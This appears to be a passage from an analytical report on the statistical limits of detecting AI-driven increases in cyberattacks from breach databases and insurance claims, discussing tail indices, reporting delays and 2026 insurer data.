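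They then recovered the inflation rate from the number of losses above the deductible, estimating it at 5.0% with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 6.5%. To do this, they had to assume that the underlying number of losses per unit of exposure was constant. They point out that a higher loss rate combined with smaller losses would fit the data equally well. An analyst studying AI can't assume a constant attack rate, because a change in that rate is one of the effects the analyst wants to measure.

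Price inflation can therefore look like AI uplift. With 5% inflation and an index of 0.7, the number of losses above a fixed dollar threshold grows by about 3.5% a year, or 19% over five years, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Raschke (2019), in *Alternative modelling and inference methods for claim size distributions*, concludes that claims need an inflation adjustment for estimating frequency, but not for estimating the index of a pure power law. Unnecessary adjustment can do harm, because the adjusted data are complete only above a higher threshold, which leaves fewer losses to analyze.

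Real losses don't follow a power law exactly, so the estimated index can change even when every loss grows by the same factor. The log-normal distribution that Shevchenko and colleagues fitted has an apparent index of 0.70 above $10 million and 0.53 above $1 million. If every loss grew tenfold, the losses above $10 million would be the ones that used to be above $1 million, and the estimated index would fall from 0.70 to 0.53. An analyst might wrongly conclude that extreme events had become relatively more common.

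Collecting smaller losses too makes it possible to distinguish more attacks from larger losses. The median of all losses doubles if every loss doubles, but stays the same if there are only more attacks of the same kind. A database that only includes losses above $100,000 doesn't have the data for this comparison, and neither does an insurer that never hears about losses below the deductible.

### Averages, medians and logarithms

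When the tail index is below 1, comparing the average loss in two periods does not work as a test for a change in severity, because the average does not converge however much data there is.

The average also depends on the number of incidents. With an index of 0.7, doubling the number of incidents typically raises the average loss by about 35%, because a larger sample is more likely to include a very large loss. If AI doubled the number of attacks without changing their size, attacks would appear more severe in a comparison of averages. The same would happen if a database began to include a larger share of incidents.

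Even if the mean and variance are finite, cyber losses vary too much for averages to be useful. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) reports 2,476 malicious incidents with a known cost in the Advisen database. The median loss was $150,000, the mean was $17.8 million and the standard deviation was $271 million, about 15 times the mean.

Suppose an analyst splits these incidents into two periods of 1,238 each, and every loss in the second period grows by the same factor. The average and the standard deviation both grow by that factor, so by the standard formula, the expected difference between the two averages never exceeds 2.3 standard errors. A test of that difference needs 2.8 standard errors for 80% power, so it couldn't reliably detect the change even if every loss became a thousand times larger.

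Logarithms solve most of this problem, since a loss of $1 billion is only 1.5 times a loss of $1 million on a logarithmic scale. A quarter of the Advisen losses were below about $20,000 and a quarter were above $1.11 million. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 3 in natural logarithms. To detect that every loss has grown by a factor c, each period needs

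n = 15.7 × 3² / (ln c)²

losses, which is about 290 for a doubling and 4,250 for a 20% increase.

Comparing medians takes more data, about 460 losses per period to detect a doubling under the same assumptions. Doubtful billion-dollar figures don't affect the median, but a change confined to the tail doesn't affect it either. If AI tripled the cost of the worst 1% of attacks, the median would stay the same.

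Actuaries also use trimmed averages, which leave out a fixed share of the extreme losses, and winsorized averages, which replace them with a less extreme value. *Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data* (2022) explains that both kinds of average are always finite, even when the ordinary average isn't. Like medians, they are more stable because the largest losses affect them less.

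To study the tail, an analyst can count how many losses exceed a fixed amount, such as $1 million. The count is the same whether the largest loss was $500 million or $5 billion. If every loss doubled and the tail index was 0.7, the number above the threshold would rise by 62%, and a baseline of 52 such losses would be enough to detect the increase. The analyst couldn't tell from the count whether attacks had become larger or more frequent.

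Counts above a high threshold also remain useful when the number of small incidents changes. If AI adds thousands of victims with small losses, the median loss and the average logarithm of losses both fall, but the number of losses above $1 million stays the same. It is therefore better to report the total count, a typical loss and the count above a threshold together.

Studies in other areas of insurance often omit some of these. *Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* (2026) examines whether American courts have become more generous to people who sue. It notes that regressions focused on the average don't show how the largest awards are changing, and that much of the literature doesn't cleanly separate the chance of winning from the size of the award. A shift in the mix of cases that reach court can also look like inflation when the legal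 environment hasn't changed.

### How long must a change last?

Researchers who study war have faced a similar problem. Large wars between states have been less common since the Second World War, a pattern known as the "long peace". *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) presents a study, first published in 2018, of whether this pattern reflects a real fall in the risk of war or could be due to chance.

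The data covered 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. War deaths have a heavier tail than most studies estimate for stolen records, with a tail index of 0.53 for wars that killed at least 7,061 people in battle. Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625 deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

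To see what chance could produce, Clauset kept each war's date and replaced its size with one drawn at random from all 95 wars. The risk never changes in these simulated histories, yet 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The violent years from 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars, were more unusual but not rare enough to reject the model of constant risk.

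The square-root test also shows no significant change between 19 large wars in 117 years and five in 64 years. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, short of the 1.96 required. It falls short even though historians chose 1940 or 1945 as the dividing line after seeing how peaceful the following decades were, which made a significant result more likely. Anyone testing for an effect of AI should choose the date of the expected change before looking at the losses.

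Clauset then extended the simulations into the future and found that the long peace would have to continue for about 100 more years to become statistically significant. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner. Clauset attributes the long wait partly to the small number of large wars, and stresses that the result doesn't rule out a real change, though it makes a dramatic one unlikely.

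Other researchers disagree about whether the data show a change. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel repeated the test with battle deaths per 100,000 of world population, which they consider the right measure of one person's risk of dying in war. Clauset objects that world population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always creates an apparent decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) lists several studies that found possible turning points, most often around 1950, and also 1965 for wars between states. The result depends partly on the denominator, and cyber analysts make a similar choice when they divide incidents by the number of firms, policies or computers.

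The estimate of a century or more uses only the dates and sizes of wars. Clauset told Nautilus that the wait might be shorter with a model that also included where each war was fought, who fought it and why. Similarly, cyber records that describe how each attack was carried out could show a change sooner than a list of dates and dollar amounts.

Large cyber incidents are much more common than large wars, which makes a change in their rate easier to detect. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* implies a rate of about 18 hacks of more than a million records a year in the United States by 2017. If these hacks were independent, detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 15 months of data before the change and 15 months after. With the fitted overdispersion factor of about 3, it would take almost four years on each side. That factor is uncertain because it comes from only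 88 hacks.

### What existing records could detect

The table applies the formulas to realistic sample sizes. The first row uses data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that has collected reports of American data breaches since 2005. Eling and colleagues counted 3,207 malicious breaches in its list through 2019, or about 214 a year. The next two rows use the rates of hacking in 2017, and the rest divide the Advisen losses into two equal periods. For counts, the table shows the smallest detectable rise in two cases, one where incidents are independent and one where they are overdispersed. The overdispersion factor is 3 for hacks of more than a million records and 3.5 for the other counts, although nobody has measured it for the first and fourth rows.

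All the figures assume complete data and no other changes between the two periods, so they are best cases for each source. Even if incidents were independent, none of the yearly counts would be large enough to reliably detect a 20% rise in attacks.

| Signal | Events in each period | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious US breaches, one year against the next | 214 | 29% rise if independent, 57% if overdispersed |
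| US hacks of more than 10,000 records, one year against the next | 77 | 50% rise if independent, about 100% if overdispersed |
| US hacks of more than a million records, one year against the next | 18 | 115% rise if independent, about 225% if overdispersed |
| Number of malicious losses above $1.11 million | 310 | 24% rise if independent, 47% if overdispersed |
| Tail index of losses above $1.11 million | 310 | Fall from 0.7 to 0.56 |
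| Average logarithm of all malicious losses | 1,238 | 40% increase in every loss |
| Median of all malicious losses | 1,238 | 53% increase in every loss |
| Average of all malicious losses | 1,238 | No increase, however large, with 80% power |

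## What do breach databases show once reporting delays are corrected?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that every incident was already in the data. This is never true for recent years, because victims take months to discover and report a breach, and the report can take years more to reach a database. Two studies have corrected for these delays. Both found that breaches were becoming more frequent, but they disagree about when the rise began. Their data end in 2021, before attackers had today's AI models.

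### Where the records come from

Eling and colleagues used three databases. The largest was Advisen's, whose staff search regulators' websites, court records, news alerts and other internet sources. Advisen creates separate records for different losses from the same incident, so the researchers merged more than 150,000 records into 111,253 incidents. Over 80% of these were in the United States. Only 5,789 incidents since 2001 had a known financial loss. About a third of the database consists of privacy violations rather than hacking, mostly cases where companies contacted consumers without permission.

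SAS OpRisk Global Data, from the software company SAS, covers all kinds of operational losses above $100,000. It has no category for cyber incidents, so Eling and colleagues searched the descriptions for relevant terms and found 2,123 incidents. The third source was the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list of American data breaches, which at the time drew on government agencies and news reports and doesn't include financial losses.

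The fourth source is the state attorneys general, who receive the breach reports that state law requires. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, by Benjamin Avanzi, Xingyun Tan, Greg Taylor and Bernard Wong, found that 17 of them published these reports in 2023. Eight gave the dates of both the breach and the report, which an analyst needs to measure the delay.

The four sources overlap heavily. Advisen uses the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list, which takes many of its entries from attorneys general, and most large incidents in the SAS data are also in Advisen. A rise in all four would therefore be much weaker evidence than a rise in four independent lists.

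The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the state attorneys general also count supplier attacks differently. When hackers broke into a booking system run by the travel company Sabre in 2017, the Clearinghouse recorded one breach, while the attorneys general recorded one for each company that had used the system and had to report. The state counts are closer to what an insurer would pay for, but a single attack can raise them sharply.

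### Why the latest months always seem to fall

Advisen records when each entry was created, so Eling and colleagues could reconstruct the database as it stood in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. In all four versions, malicious incidents seemed to be declining in the most recent months. The first three declines disappeared as Advisen later added incidents from those months.

The median time from an incident to its first notice was 33 days, and the median time from first notice to entry in the database was 538 days. The averages were 182 and 836 days, or nearly three years in total. Much of the second delay came from a backlog, because Advisen began collecting data in 2007 but created most of its entries years later, especially between 2016 and 2018.

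State records have shorter delays but show the same pattern. By the middle of 2021, Indiana had received 341 reports of small breaches (those affecting fewer than 250 residents) that occurred in the first quarter of 2020, and 61 for the second quarter of 2021. The second count is more than 80% lower, but reports for the earlier quarter had five more quarters to arrive. Counting only reports received in the same quarter as the breach, the totals were 63 and 61.

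Insurers call the missing incidents "incurred but not reported" (IBNR) and estimate their number with a run-off triangle. Each row of the triangle is a quarter in which breaches occurred, and each column shows how many had been reported within a given time. In this invented example, 200 breaches occur every quarter and victims report all of them within a year.

| Quarter of breach | Reported after 1 quarter | After 2 quarters | After 3 quarters | After 4 quarters |
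|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 60 | 130 | 160 | 200 |
| April to June | 60 | 130 | 160 | |
| July to September | 60 | 130 | | |
| October to December | 60 | | | |

At the end of the year, the four quarters have 200, 160, 130 and 60 reported breaches, although the same number occurred in each. The standard method, called the chain ladder, estimates how many breaches are still unreported from how the counts for earlier quarters grew. Those counts grew by a factor of 2.17 in the first quarter after the breaches occurred, 1.23 in the second and 1.25 in the third. The estimate for the last quarter is therefore 60 × 2.17 × 1.23 × 1.25, or about 200.

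Correcting for reporting delays only accounts for breaches that victims will eventually report. Bisogni and colleagues point out that an unknown number remain hidden despite the notification laws.

### Correcting Advisen in two stages

Advisen's delay has two parts, so Eling and colleagues corrected it in two stages. They started with the later part, the time between an incident first being noticed and Advisen entering it. For all incidents first noticed in a given month, they estimated how many Advisen would eventually enter and divided this by the number entered so far. They scaled up the incident counts by this ratio, then used a second model to add the incidents that nobody had noticed yet.

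Suppose Advisen has entered 40 incidents that came to light in January 2021, and the first model estimates that it will eventually enter 100. The ratio is 2.5, so if eight of the 40 occurred in October 2020, they count as 20. The second model then estimates how many more October incidents will come to light after January.

A low count for a recent month could mean few incidents or slow reporting, so the researchers modelled both at once. In their model, each month's total followed a negative binomial distribution around a smooth trend with a seasonal pattern. The delay model estimated what share of the incidents still missing would appear in each following month. If this share were always 20%, then 20% of incidents would appear in the first month, 16% (20% of the remaining 80%) in the second, and so on. Of the three models they tried, this one fitted past data best.

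They then looked for dates when the trend changed. The test takes many random stretches of the series and compares one straight line through the whole stretch with two lines that meet or break at some date:

R = 2 × ln[(L₁ × L₂) / L₀]

L₁ and L₂ are the likelihoods of the data before and after the date when each side has its own line, and L₀ is the likelihood when both sides share a single line. A large R means that two lines fit much better than one. The method picks the shortest stretch where R exceeds a threshold, since a short stretch is less likely to contain several changes. It then repeats the search on either side.

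The corrected number of malicious incidents grew roughly exponentially for most of two decades. On a logarithmic scale, the series was nearly straight, apart from a dip between March 2018 and December 2019. On an ordinary scale, the test found four change points, in November 2015, March 2018, June 2019 and July 2020, but any exponential curve looks like a series of increasingly steep lines on that scale.

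In their final test, the researchers added random noise to allow for correlation between neighbouring months, and even the dip was no longer significant. But noise can also hide real changes, and they reported the result with the fewest change points among those they obtained with different random noise. The growth rate may therefore have changed without the test detecting it.

Eling and colleagues' 2022 version found six change points on an ordinary scale, including a decline from February 2017. It combined all types of incident, including privacy cases, which peaked around 2017 and then fell sharply. Because these cases include lawsuits over unwanted phone calls, total Advisen counts don't measure attacker activity alone.

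If the exponential trend is real, a record number of attacks in 2026 would not by itself be a sign of AI uplift, since the trend would have produced a record anyway. To suggest uplift, attacks would have to grow faster than the trend predicts.

### Is the growth real?

Avanzi and colleagues doubt that databases like Advisen's can answer this question. They say recorded incidents could rise even if attacks did not, because states introduced reporting laws at different times, journalists began to pay more attention to cybersecurity, and the companies that maintain the databases added new sources.

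Reporting laws can greatly increase the number of recorded breaches. When Australia replaced voluntary breach reporting with a mandatory scheme, notifications rose by 712% in a year. California began requiring reports to its attorney general in 2012, and that office supplied almost 10% of the entries in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list.

Correcting for delay doesn't solve this problem. If Advisen would have missed a certain kind of incident in 2008 but found it in 2018, the delay model can't account for similar earlier incidents that Advisen never recorded, so better coverage appears as growth. Avanzi and colleagues also object that the correction is opaque. It includes a term that lets delays change over time, but the paper doesn't give the term's form.

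As supporting evidence, Eling and colleagues report that malicious incidents also increased in the SAS data after correction, while operational losses in general declined. SAS only includes losses above $100,000, so an increase in trivial incidents can't explain the rise, although inflation pushes more incidents over that threshold every year. Two other studies found that companies also discussed cyber risk more over time in earnings calls and annual filings. This is weaker support, because growing attention to cyber risk could increase both the discussion and the number of recorded incidents.

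They also tested whether Advisen favours large incidents. If it does, a new notification law should bring in smaller losses and smaller firms. They compared the six months before and after each law in 17 states and found few significant differences. This provides little reassurance, because some states had as few as ten incidents in each period. With ten known losses in each period and the spread of losses in the previous section, comparing average logarithms would reliably detect a change only if losses grew or shrank about 40-fold.

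### Three conclusions about severity

To study severity without relying on averages, Eling and colleagues treated each year's whole distribution of losses as a single observation and tested whether its centre or spread had changed. They reached different conclusions in successive versions of the paper.

| Version | Incidents compared | Conclusion about financial losses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | All types together | Typical losses became smaller after the early 2000s |
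| June 2023 | Malicious and accidental separately | No significant change for malicious incidents |
| Later abstract | Malicious and other types separately | Malicious losses have become larger since 2018 |

The conclusions differ less than they seem to. The 2022 version suggested that losses had become smaller because small firms were also becoming victims, or because new laws made small incidents harder to hide. The 2023 version also found a shift towards smaller malicious losses after 2003, followed by a shift towards larger ones after 2018. The second shift appeared in Advisen but not in SAS, and most of the paper's change points were significant only under the less strict of two tests. In 2023 the researchers considered the post-2018 shift too weak to call a change, but the later abstract presents it as a finding.

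Late reporting probably doesn't explain the shift toward larger losses. In the state records, large breaches take longer to report than small ones, so the most recent years should be missing more of the large ones, which would make losses seem smaller. But the shift could have occurred because different kinds of victims began publishing their costs, since only about 5% of malicious incidents in Advisen have a known loss. The data also cover only about two years after 2018. It is reasonable to suspect that attacks were becoming more expensive before capable AI, but the evidence is too weak to use as a baseline.

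The tests on the tail index were similarly inconclusive. The researchers divided the data at each possible date, estimated the index for several shorter periods on each side, and compared the two averages:

BF = (average index before − average index after) / √(s₁²/q₁ + s₂²/q₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the estimates on each side, and q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of periods. For malicious financial losses, the tail seemed stable or slightly lighter in recent years. The 2023 version's introduction instead describes the tail index for malicious incidents as decreasing, which would mean a heavier tail.

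For all malicious losses in Advisen, the preferred estimate of the tail index, based on only the 87 largest losses, was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.17). If half of these losses came before a change and half after, a test with 80% power could detect a fall from 0.90 to about 0.49, but would probably miss a smaller fall. The data are therefore consistent with both a constant tail and a fairly large change.

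### What the state records show

Avanzi and colleagues chose records from state attorneys general because the law determines which breaches they include. They analysed records from California, Delaware, Indiana, Maine, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon and Washington, and left out breaches from before each state's reporting requirement took effect. They also separated breaches by the number of residents affected, since reporting thresholds differ between states. This gave 15 series covering parts of the period from 2012 to 2021.

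Their model begins with the same idea as the chain ladder:

expected reports = α_i × β_j

Here α_i is the number of breaches that occurred in quarter i, and β_j is the share that victims report in the jth quarter, counting the quarter of the breach as the first. The chain ladder assumes that these shares never change. Avanzi and colleagues let them change gradually, and used smooth curves to avoid estimating a separate number for every cell. They added terms for a few unusual quarters and excluded some others.

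The corrected number of breaches was relatively stable until the end of 2019, rose abruptly in the first quarter of 2020 and then stayed high or kept rising. This happened in nearly all the states and for both small and large breaches. Without the correction, breaches would have appeared to decline after 2020.

The jump was large enough to see without a model. By mid-2021, Indiana had received about 1,120 reports of small breaches from 2020, compared with about 720 from 2019. Under the square-root test from the previous section, the difference is about five standard errors, even with an overdispersion factor of 3.5, so ordinary variation is an unlikely explanation.

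A few supplier attacks could still account for part of the increase. In North Dakota, victims reported 29 large breaches that occurred in the first quarter of 2020, but no more than five from any quarter of 2019. None of the 29 reports arrived in the quarter of the breach, and 18 arrived two quarters later, as one would expect if a supplier had told many clients at the same time. The higher level in later quarters is better evidence of a lasting change than the count for that one quarter.

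The agreement between states is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that loses data on people in five states may have to report the breach five times, and Avanzi and colleagues didn't remove these duplicates. They suggest the rise supports the theory that the pandemic made cyber incidents more common. Whatever the cause, the rise came before criminals could have gained much from AI.

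For the years before 2020, Eling and colleagues found exponential growth in attacks, while Avanzi and colleagues found little growth in breaches. The studies measured slightly different things, since Advisen covers extortion and outages around the world and the state records cover only breaches of personal data, including accidental ones. But Advisen's coverage expanded greatly in those years, and the rules for the state records stayed much the same, so the state records are more convincing for American data breaches.

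Their main weakness is the assumption that victims always report the same share of the breaches they are required to report. Higher fines or better legal advice could increase that share even if the law's definition of a breach stayed the same.

### When the delay itself changes

Avanzi and colleagues also found that reports were taking longer to arrive. The average delay for large Californian breaches rose from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 in late 2021. For small breaches in Indiana, it rose from 2.2 quarters in 2017 to 2.9 in 2021. Delays rose in all of the four largest series except Montana's, where they fell slightly. Most states don't publish the date of discovery, so the researchers couldn't determine whether victims were slower to notice breaches or slower to report them.

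The table shows the share of large Californian breaches reported within each time, calculated from the model's published coefficients.

| Date of breach | Within 1 quarter | Within 2 quarters | Within 3 quarters | Within 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | 30% | 66% | 80% | 86% |
| Early 2017 | 28% | 61% | 75% | 83% |
| Late 2021 | 12% | 50% | 70% | 83% |

In early 2012 it took two quarters for 65% of breaches to be reported, and by late 2021 it took three. The share reported within a year has barely changed since 2017, so the slower reporting mostly affects the newest data, which an analyst would need for an early warning.

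Suppose an analyst assumes that victims report 65% of breaches within two quarters, but the true share has fallen to 50%. The old period had 200 breaches and the new period has 260, a rise of 30%. Victims report half of the 260, or 130, within two quarters. The analyst divides 130 by 0.65, gets 200 and concludes that the number of breaches has not changed.

The estimated growth equals the true growth multiplied by the true share and divided by the assumed share. Here that is 1.3 × 0.50 / 0.65 = 1. If reporting instead sped up from 50% to 65%, perhaps because of a stricter deadline, an analyst using the old share would estimate a 30% rise when there was none.

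Estimates of recent breaches from the Indiana records depend heavily on the assumed reporting delay. For small breaches, the coefficients imply that victims reported about 47% in the quarter of the breach in 2017 but only about 15% by mid-2021. The 61 reports for the second quarter of 2021 imply about 130 breaches if the 2017 share still applied, which is fewer than in a typical quarter of 2019, but about 400 under the 2021 share, which is more than twice the typical 2019 number. Chance alone would give the count of 61 a standard deviation of about eight, or 13%, which is small compared with the threefold difference between the two estimates.

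The newer share is partly an extrapolation, based on the assumption that the trend from earlier quarters continued. In mid-2021, nobody could know what fraction of that quarter's breaches had been reported, because most of the reports hadn't arrived.

Counting breaches by the date of the report avoids this estimate but introduces other errors. In the last quarter of 2017, Indiana received 24% fewer reports of small breaches than the model would otherwise have predicted, and in the next quarter 31% more. It seems that some reports were delayed into the next quarter. If the number of breaches was constant, this shift alone would make reports rise by about 72% between the two quarters.

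### How complete are 2025 and 2026?

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breaches* is still growing and now uses only government sources. On November 25, 2026, it listed 106,453 notifications, grouped into 40,116 separate breaches that affected 5.93 billion individuals. The number of individuals is many times the American population because the same people appear in many breaches.

These totals are cumulative since 2005, so they are not evidence of a rise or fall in 2025 or 2026. Subtracting an earlier total wouldn't give a yearly count either, because the entries added since then include breaches from earlier years. The list is also hard to compare with the one older studies used, which had about 9,000 breaches up to 2019 and included news reports. The number of notifications is an even worse measure of attacks, because each breach now has about 2.7 on average, and that ratio depends on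 how many authorities each victim must inform.

The Californian delays give a rough idea of how complete a good state register would be. If the late-2021 pattern still holds, by the end of 2026 the register will contain about 92% of the large breaches that occurred in 2025 but only about 54% of those from 2026. Within 2026, completeness will fall from 83% for the first quarter to 12% for the last. The register would therefore show about 42% fewer large breaches in 2026 than in 2025 if the true number stayed the same, and about 24% fewer even if the true number rose by 30%.

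This estimate applies one state's reporting delays to breaches five years later, so it could be quite inaccurate. If delays have continued to lengthen since 2021, the data for 2026 are even less complete than estimated.

A count by date of report would be final soon after the end of the year, but it would respond slowly to a sudden change. With the same delays and a constant number of breaches, about 46% of the reports received in 2026 would concern breaches from earlier years. If AI doubled the number of breaches from July 2026 onwards, the true total for the year would be 50% higher, but the number of reports received by December would be only about 16% higher. A year-on-year comparison could not reliably detect a rise that small, even with the largest series in the previous section's table.

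The incidents of October 2026, which prompted talk of a "Black October", will take even longer to appear in breach databases. If reporting follows the Californian pattern, victims would have reported about one in eight of the fourth quarter's large breaches by the end of December, half by the end of March 2027, and 83% by the end of September 2027.

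## Do insurance claims show an effect of AI?

Breach databases are still missing many incidents from 2026, but some insurers and brokers have already published figures for that year. Up to June, their figures show more claims for some kinds of fraud but no clear effect of AI. One broker's count for October rose much more sharply, but it compares only two fortnights.

### What a claim leaves out

An insurer records what it has paid or expects to pay, which can differ greatly from what the victim lost. The deductible removes small losses and the policy limit caps large ones. In this invented example, three firms each have a $250,000 deductible and a policy that pays at most $10 million, and then every loss doubles.

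| Original loss | Insurer pays | Doubled loss | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Nothing | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| $1 million | $750,000 | $2 million | $1.75 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | $80 million | $10 million |

The victims' losses double, but the insurer's rise by only 11%. The insurer pays three claims instead of two, so the average payment falls by 26%. An analyst who saw only the payments would conclude that attacks had become more frequent and less severe.

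Claims also take time to develop. Insurers usually measure incurred losses, which are what they have paid plus an estimate of what they still owe, and that estimate changes as lawyers and investigators work. Resilience, which insures mid-sized and large companies, warns in its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) that its losses for the first half of 2026 will rise as claims mature. In September 2025, Claims Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Costlier as Threat Actors Become More Systematic* (2025) reported that social engineering, the tricking of employees, accounted for 60% of Resilience's losses in the first half of that year. The 2026 report gives 46.9% for the same six months. Later claims development or a change of definition could explain the difference.

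Most victims have no cyber insurance. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, cites an estimate that cyber insurance covers about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Small and medium-sized firms, where Murphy and Stone expect many new attacks, have the least cover. Policies also often exclude state-sponsored attacks.

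Insured firms seem to recover most of their costs. The broker Willis analysed 5,500 claims from 95 countries and found that insurance covered more than 95% of the average data breach loss, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). The losses missing from claims data are therefore mainly those of uninsured firms.

The group of insured firms also changes. Total US cyber premiums rose in 2025, but Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the rating agency AM Best found them basically flat after adjusting for the insurer Beazley, which had moved a block of business from an offshore company to the United States. Such a move can add claims to the US total even if attacks do not increase. AM Best's *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* notes that large companies have been leaving the commercial market for captives,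 which are insurers they own themselves. This can remove claims from the total.

### A better denominator

Insurers can measure claims per policy, which separates growth in attacks from growth in their own business. A public breach database can't provide this rate. Resilience's claims roughly doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but its claims per 100 policies rose 36%, from 33.7 to 45.9. The rest of the increase came from selling more policies.

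However, claims per policy depend on the size of the insured firms. In Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), American firms with revenue of at least $1 billion made about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, while firms with less than $100 million made about 1.4. If an insurer had only these two groups of clients and its share of large ones grew from 10% to 20%, its overall claim rate would rise by 38% even if neither group's rate changed. Claims per policy are therefore most useful when insurers report them by client size, as Chubb does.

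Official US statistics have a weaker denominator, premiums, which depend on prices as well as on the amount of insurance sold. Insurers must report their claim counts and premiums, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. AM Best counted eight consecutive quarters of price cuts up to March 2026. If claims stay at $60 million while premiums fall from $100 million to $90 million, the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) rises from 60% to 67%.

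### What Resilience found

Resilience looked specifically for AI in its claims and found no losses in the first half of 2026 from AI-specific methods, such as prompt injection (planting instructions that hijack an AI system) or the misuse of AI agents. It also found no sign of a fully automated attack, or of a vulnerability discovered by a frontier model. Such a discovery would be hard to recognise, because a victim can usually see which flaw the attackers used but not how they learned of it.

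This result is based on few losses. Resilience doesn't publish its number of claims, but 828 is the smallest total that fits the percentages it gives for six causes of loss. Only 3.4% of claims had led to a loss, which would be about 28 of 828. If one in ten claims with a loss came from AI-specific attacks, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none among 28.

The report's best-known finding is that phishing, other social engineering and transfer fraud accounted for 85.3% of incurred losses in the first half of 2026, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Resilience attributes much of this to AI, which it says has made social engineering more convincing. Social engineering made up only 21.7% of claims by number, and that figure includes some accidents, such as misdirected mail.

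The share of losses from one origin can rise because losses from other origins fall. Total losses per 100 policies in each period can be calculated by multiplying Resilience's claims per 100 policies by the share of claims with a loss and by the average loss. Multiplying that total by Resilience's published percentage for each origin gives the losses from that origin.

| Per 100 policies | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
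|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 49.6 | 33.7 | 45.9 |
| Social engineering claims | 5.9 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| All incurred losses | $2.64 million | $1.93 million | $0.73 million |
| Losses from social engineering | $0.47 million | $0.90 million | $0.63 million |
| Losses from vendor incidents | $2.15 million | $0.65 million | $0.02 million |

Losses from social engineering were only a third higher in 2026 than in 2024, and lower than in 2025. Their share of total losses rose so much mainly because vendor losses almost disappeared. The first half of 2024 included the attacks on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, and CDK Global, a supplier to car dealers. Nothing comparable happened in early 2026. If vendor losses had stayed at their 2024 level, social engineering would have accounted for about 22% of losses in 2026 instead of 85%. The 2026 losses will grow as claims mature,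 but the table still shows that social engineering's share of losses is a poor measure of AI's effect.

The number of social engineering claims is better evidence. Per policy, it rose by 69% in two years and by 24% in the last year. We would expect a rise if AI helped attackers deceive people. But if the total of 828 is right, there were about 180 such claims in the latest period and about 100 a year earlier, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the one-year rise even if every claim was independent.

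The overall claim rate is less informative, because much of its rise came from lawsuits over wrongful data collection, mostly by tracking tools on websites. These lawsuits grew from 7.3% of claims to 16.7% in a year. Without them, claims per policy rose by 22% instead of 36%. Almost a third of all claims involved vendors, and the dominant vendor incident of the period was the theft of data from the learning platform Canvas. Claims from the same incident are not independent, so the 22% rise is not clear evidence of more attacks either.

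### Do other insurers agree?

*AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the frequency of Travelers' claims for financial fraud and business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account, rose by 57% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. These make up about half of Travelers' cyber claims. Coalition, another insurer, had a similar mix in 2025, when email compromise and transfer fraud made up 58% of its claims, according to McDonald Hopkins' *How AI Is rewriting the anatomy of cyber loss*.

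AI should help criminals commit transfer fraud, since a model can write fluent messages in any language and imitate a voice. Yet transfer fraud fell from 11.3% of Resilience's claims to 4.7%, and by about 43% per policy, over the same period in which another insurer saw it rise. Resilience's clients have average revenue of about $2 billion, so fraudsters may have turned to smaller firms, or large companies may have become better at checking payments. Resilience's starting point, the first half of 2025, was also unusually high.

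They also disagree about how ransomware attackers get in. Extortion accounted for 73% of Resilience's losses in early 2026 and social engineering for 85%. These add up to 158%, so at least 58% of all losses must have come from extortion that began with someone being tricked. But At-Bay, another cyber insurer, found that none of its ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email and 87% began with a remote access service, such as the virtual private networks (VPNs) that employees use to connect from home (Help Net Security, *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*).

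Both could be describing the same attacks. Resilience found that infostealers (programs that steal passwords) had often infected a victim's systems before the extortion, in many cases after an employee clicked a fake software update. If a criminal later uses a stolen password to log in through a VPN, one insurer can code the claim as social engineering and another as remote access. A trend in either category could therefore come from investigators tracing attacks further back toward their start.

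The most striking evidence on severity comes from Chubb, whose average claim from large US firms doubled from $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, which was 586% above 2021. Beinsure's *US Cyber Insurance Market Grows as Large-Business Claim Severity Doubles* (2026) includes official market data from state regulators, but its severity figures are identical to Chubb's, so they probably reflect that one insurer's claims rather than an independent official measurement.

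Claims from these firms fell at the same time, from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies. Total losses per policy therefore rose by about 31%, much less than the average claim did. If the claims that disappeared were mostly small, their disappearance alone could have raised the average claim by up to 52%. Chubb attributes the larger claims to business interruption and the rising cost of privacy lawsuits. AI may have contributed to some of the interruptions, but it doesn't explain why lawsuits became more expensive.

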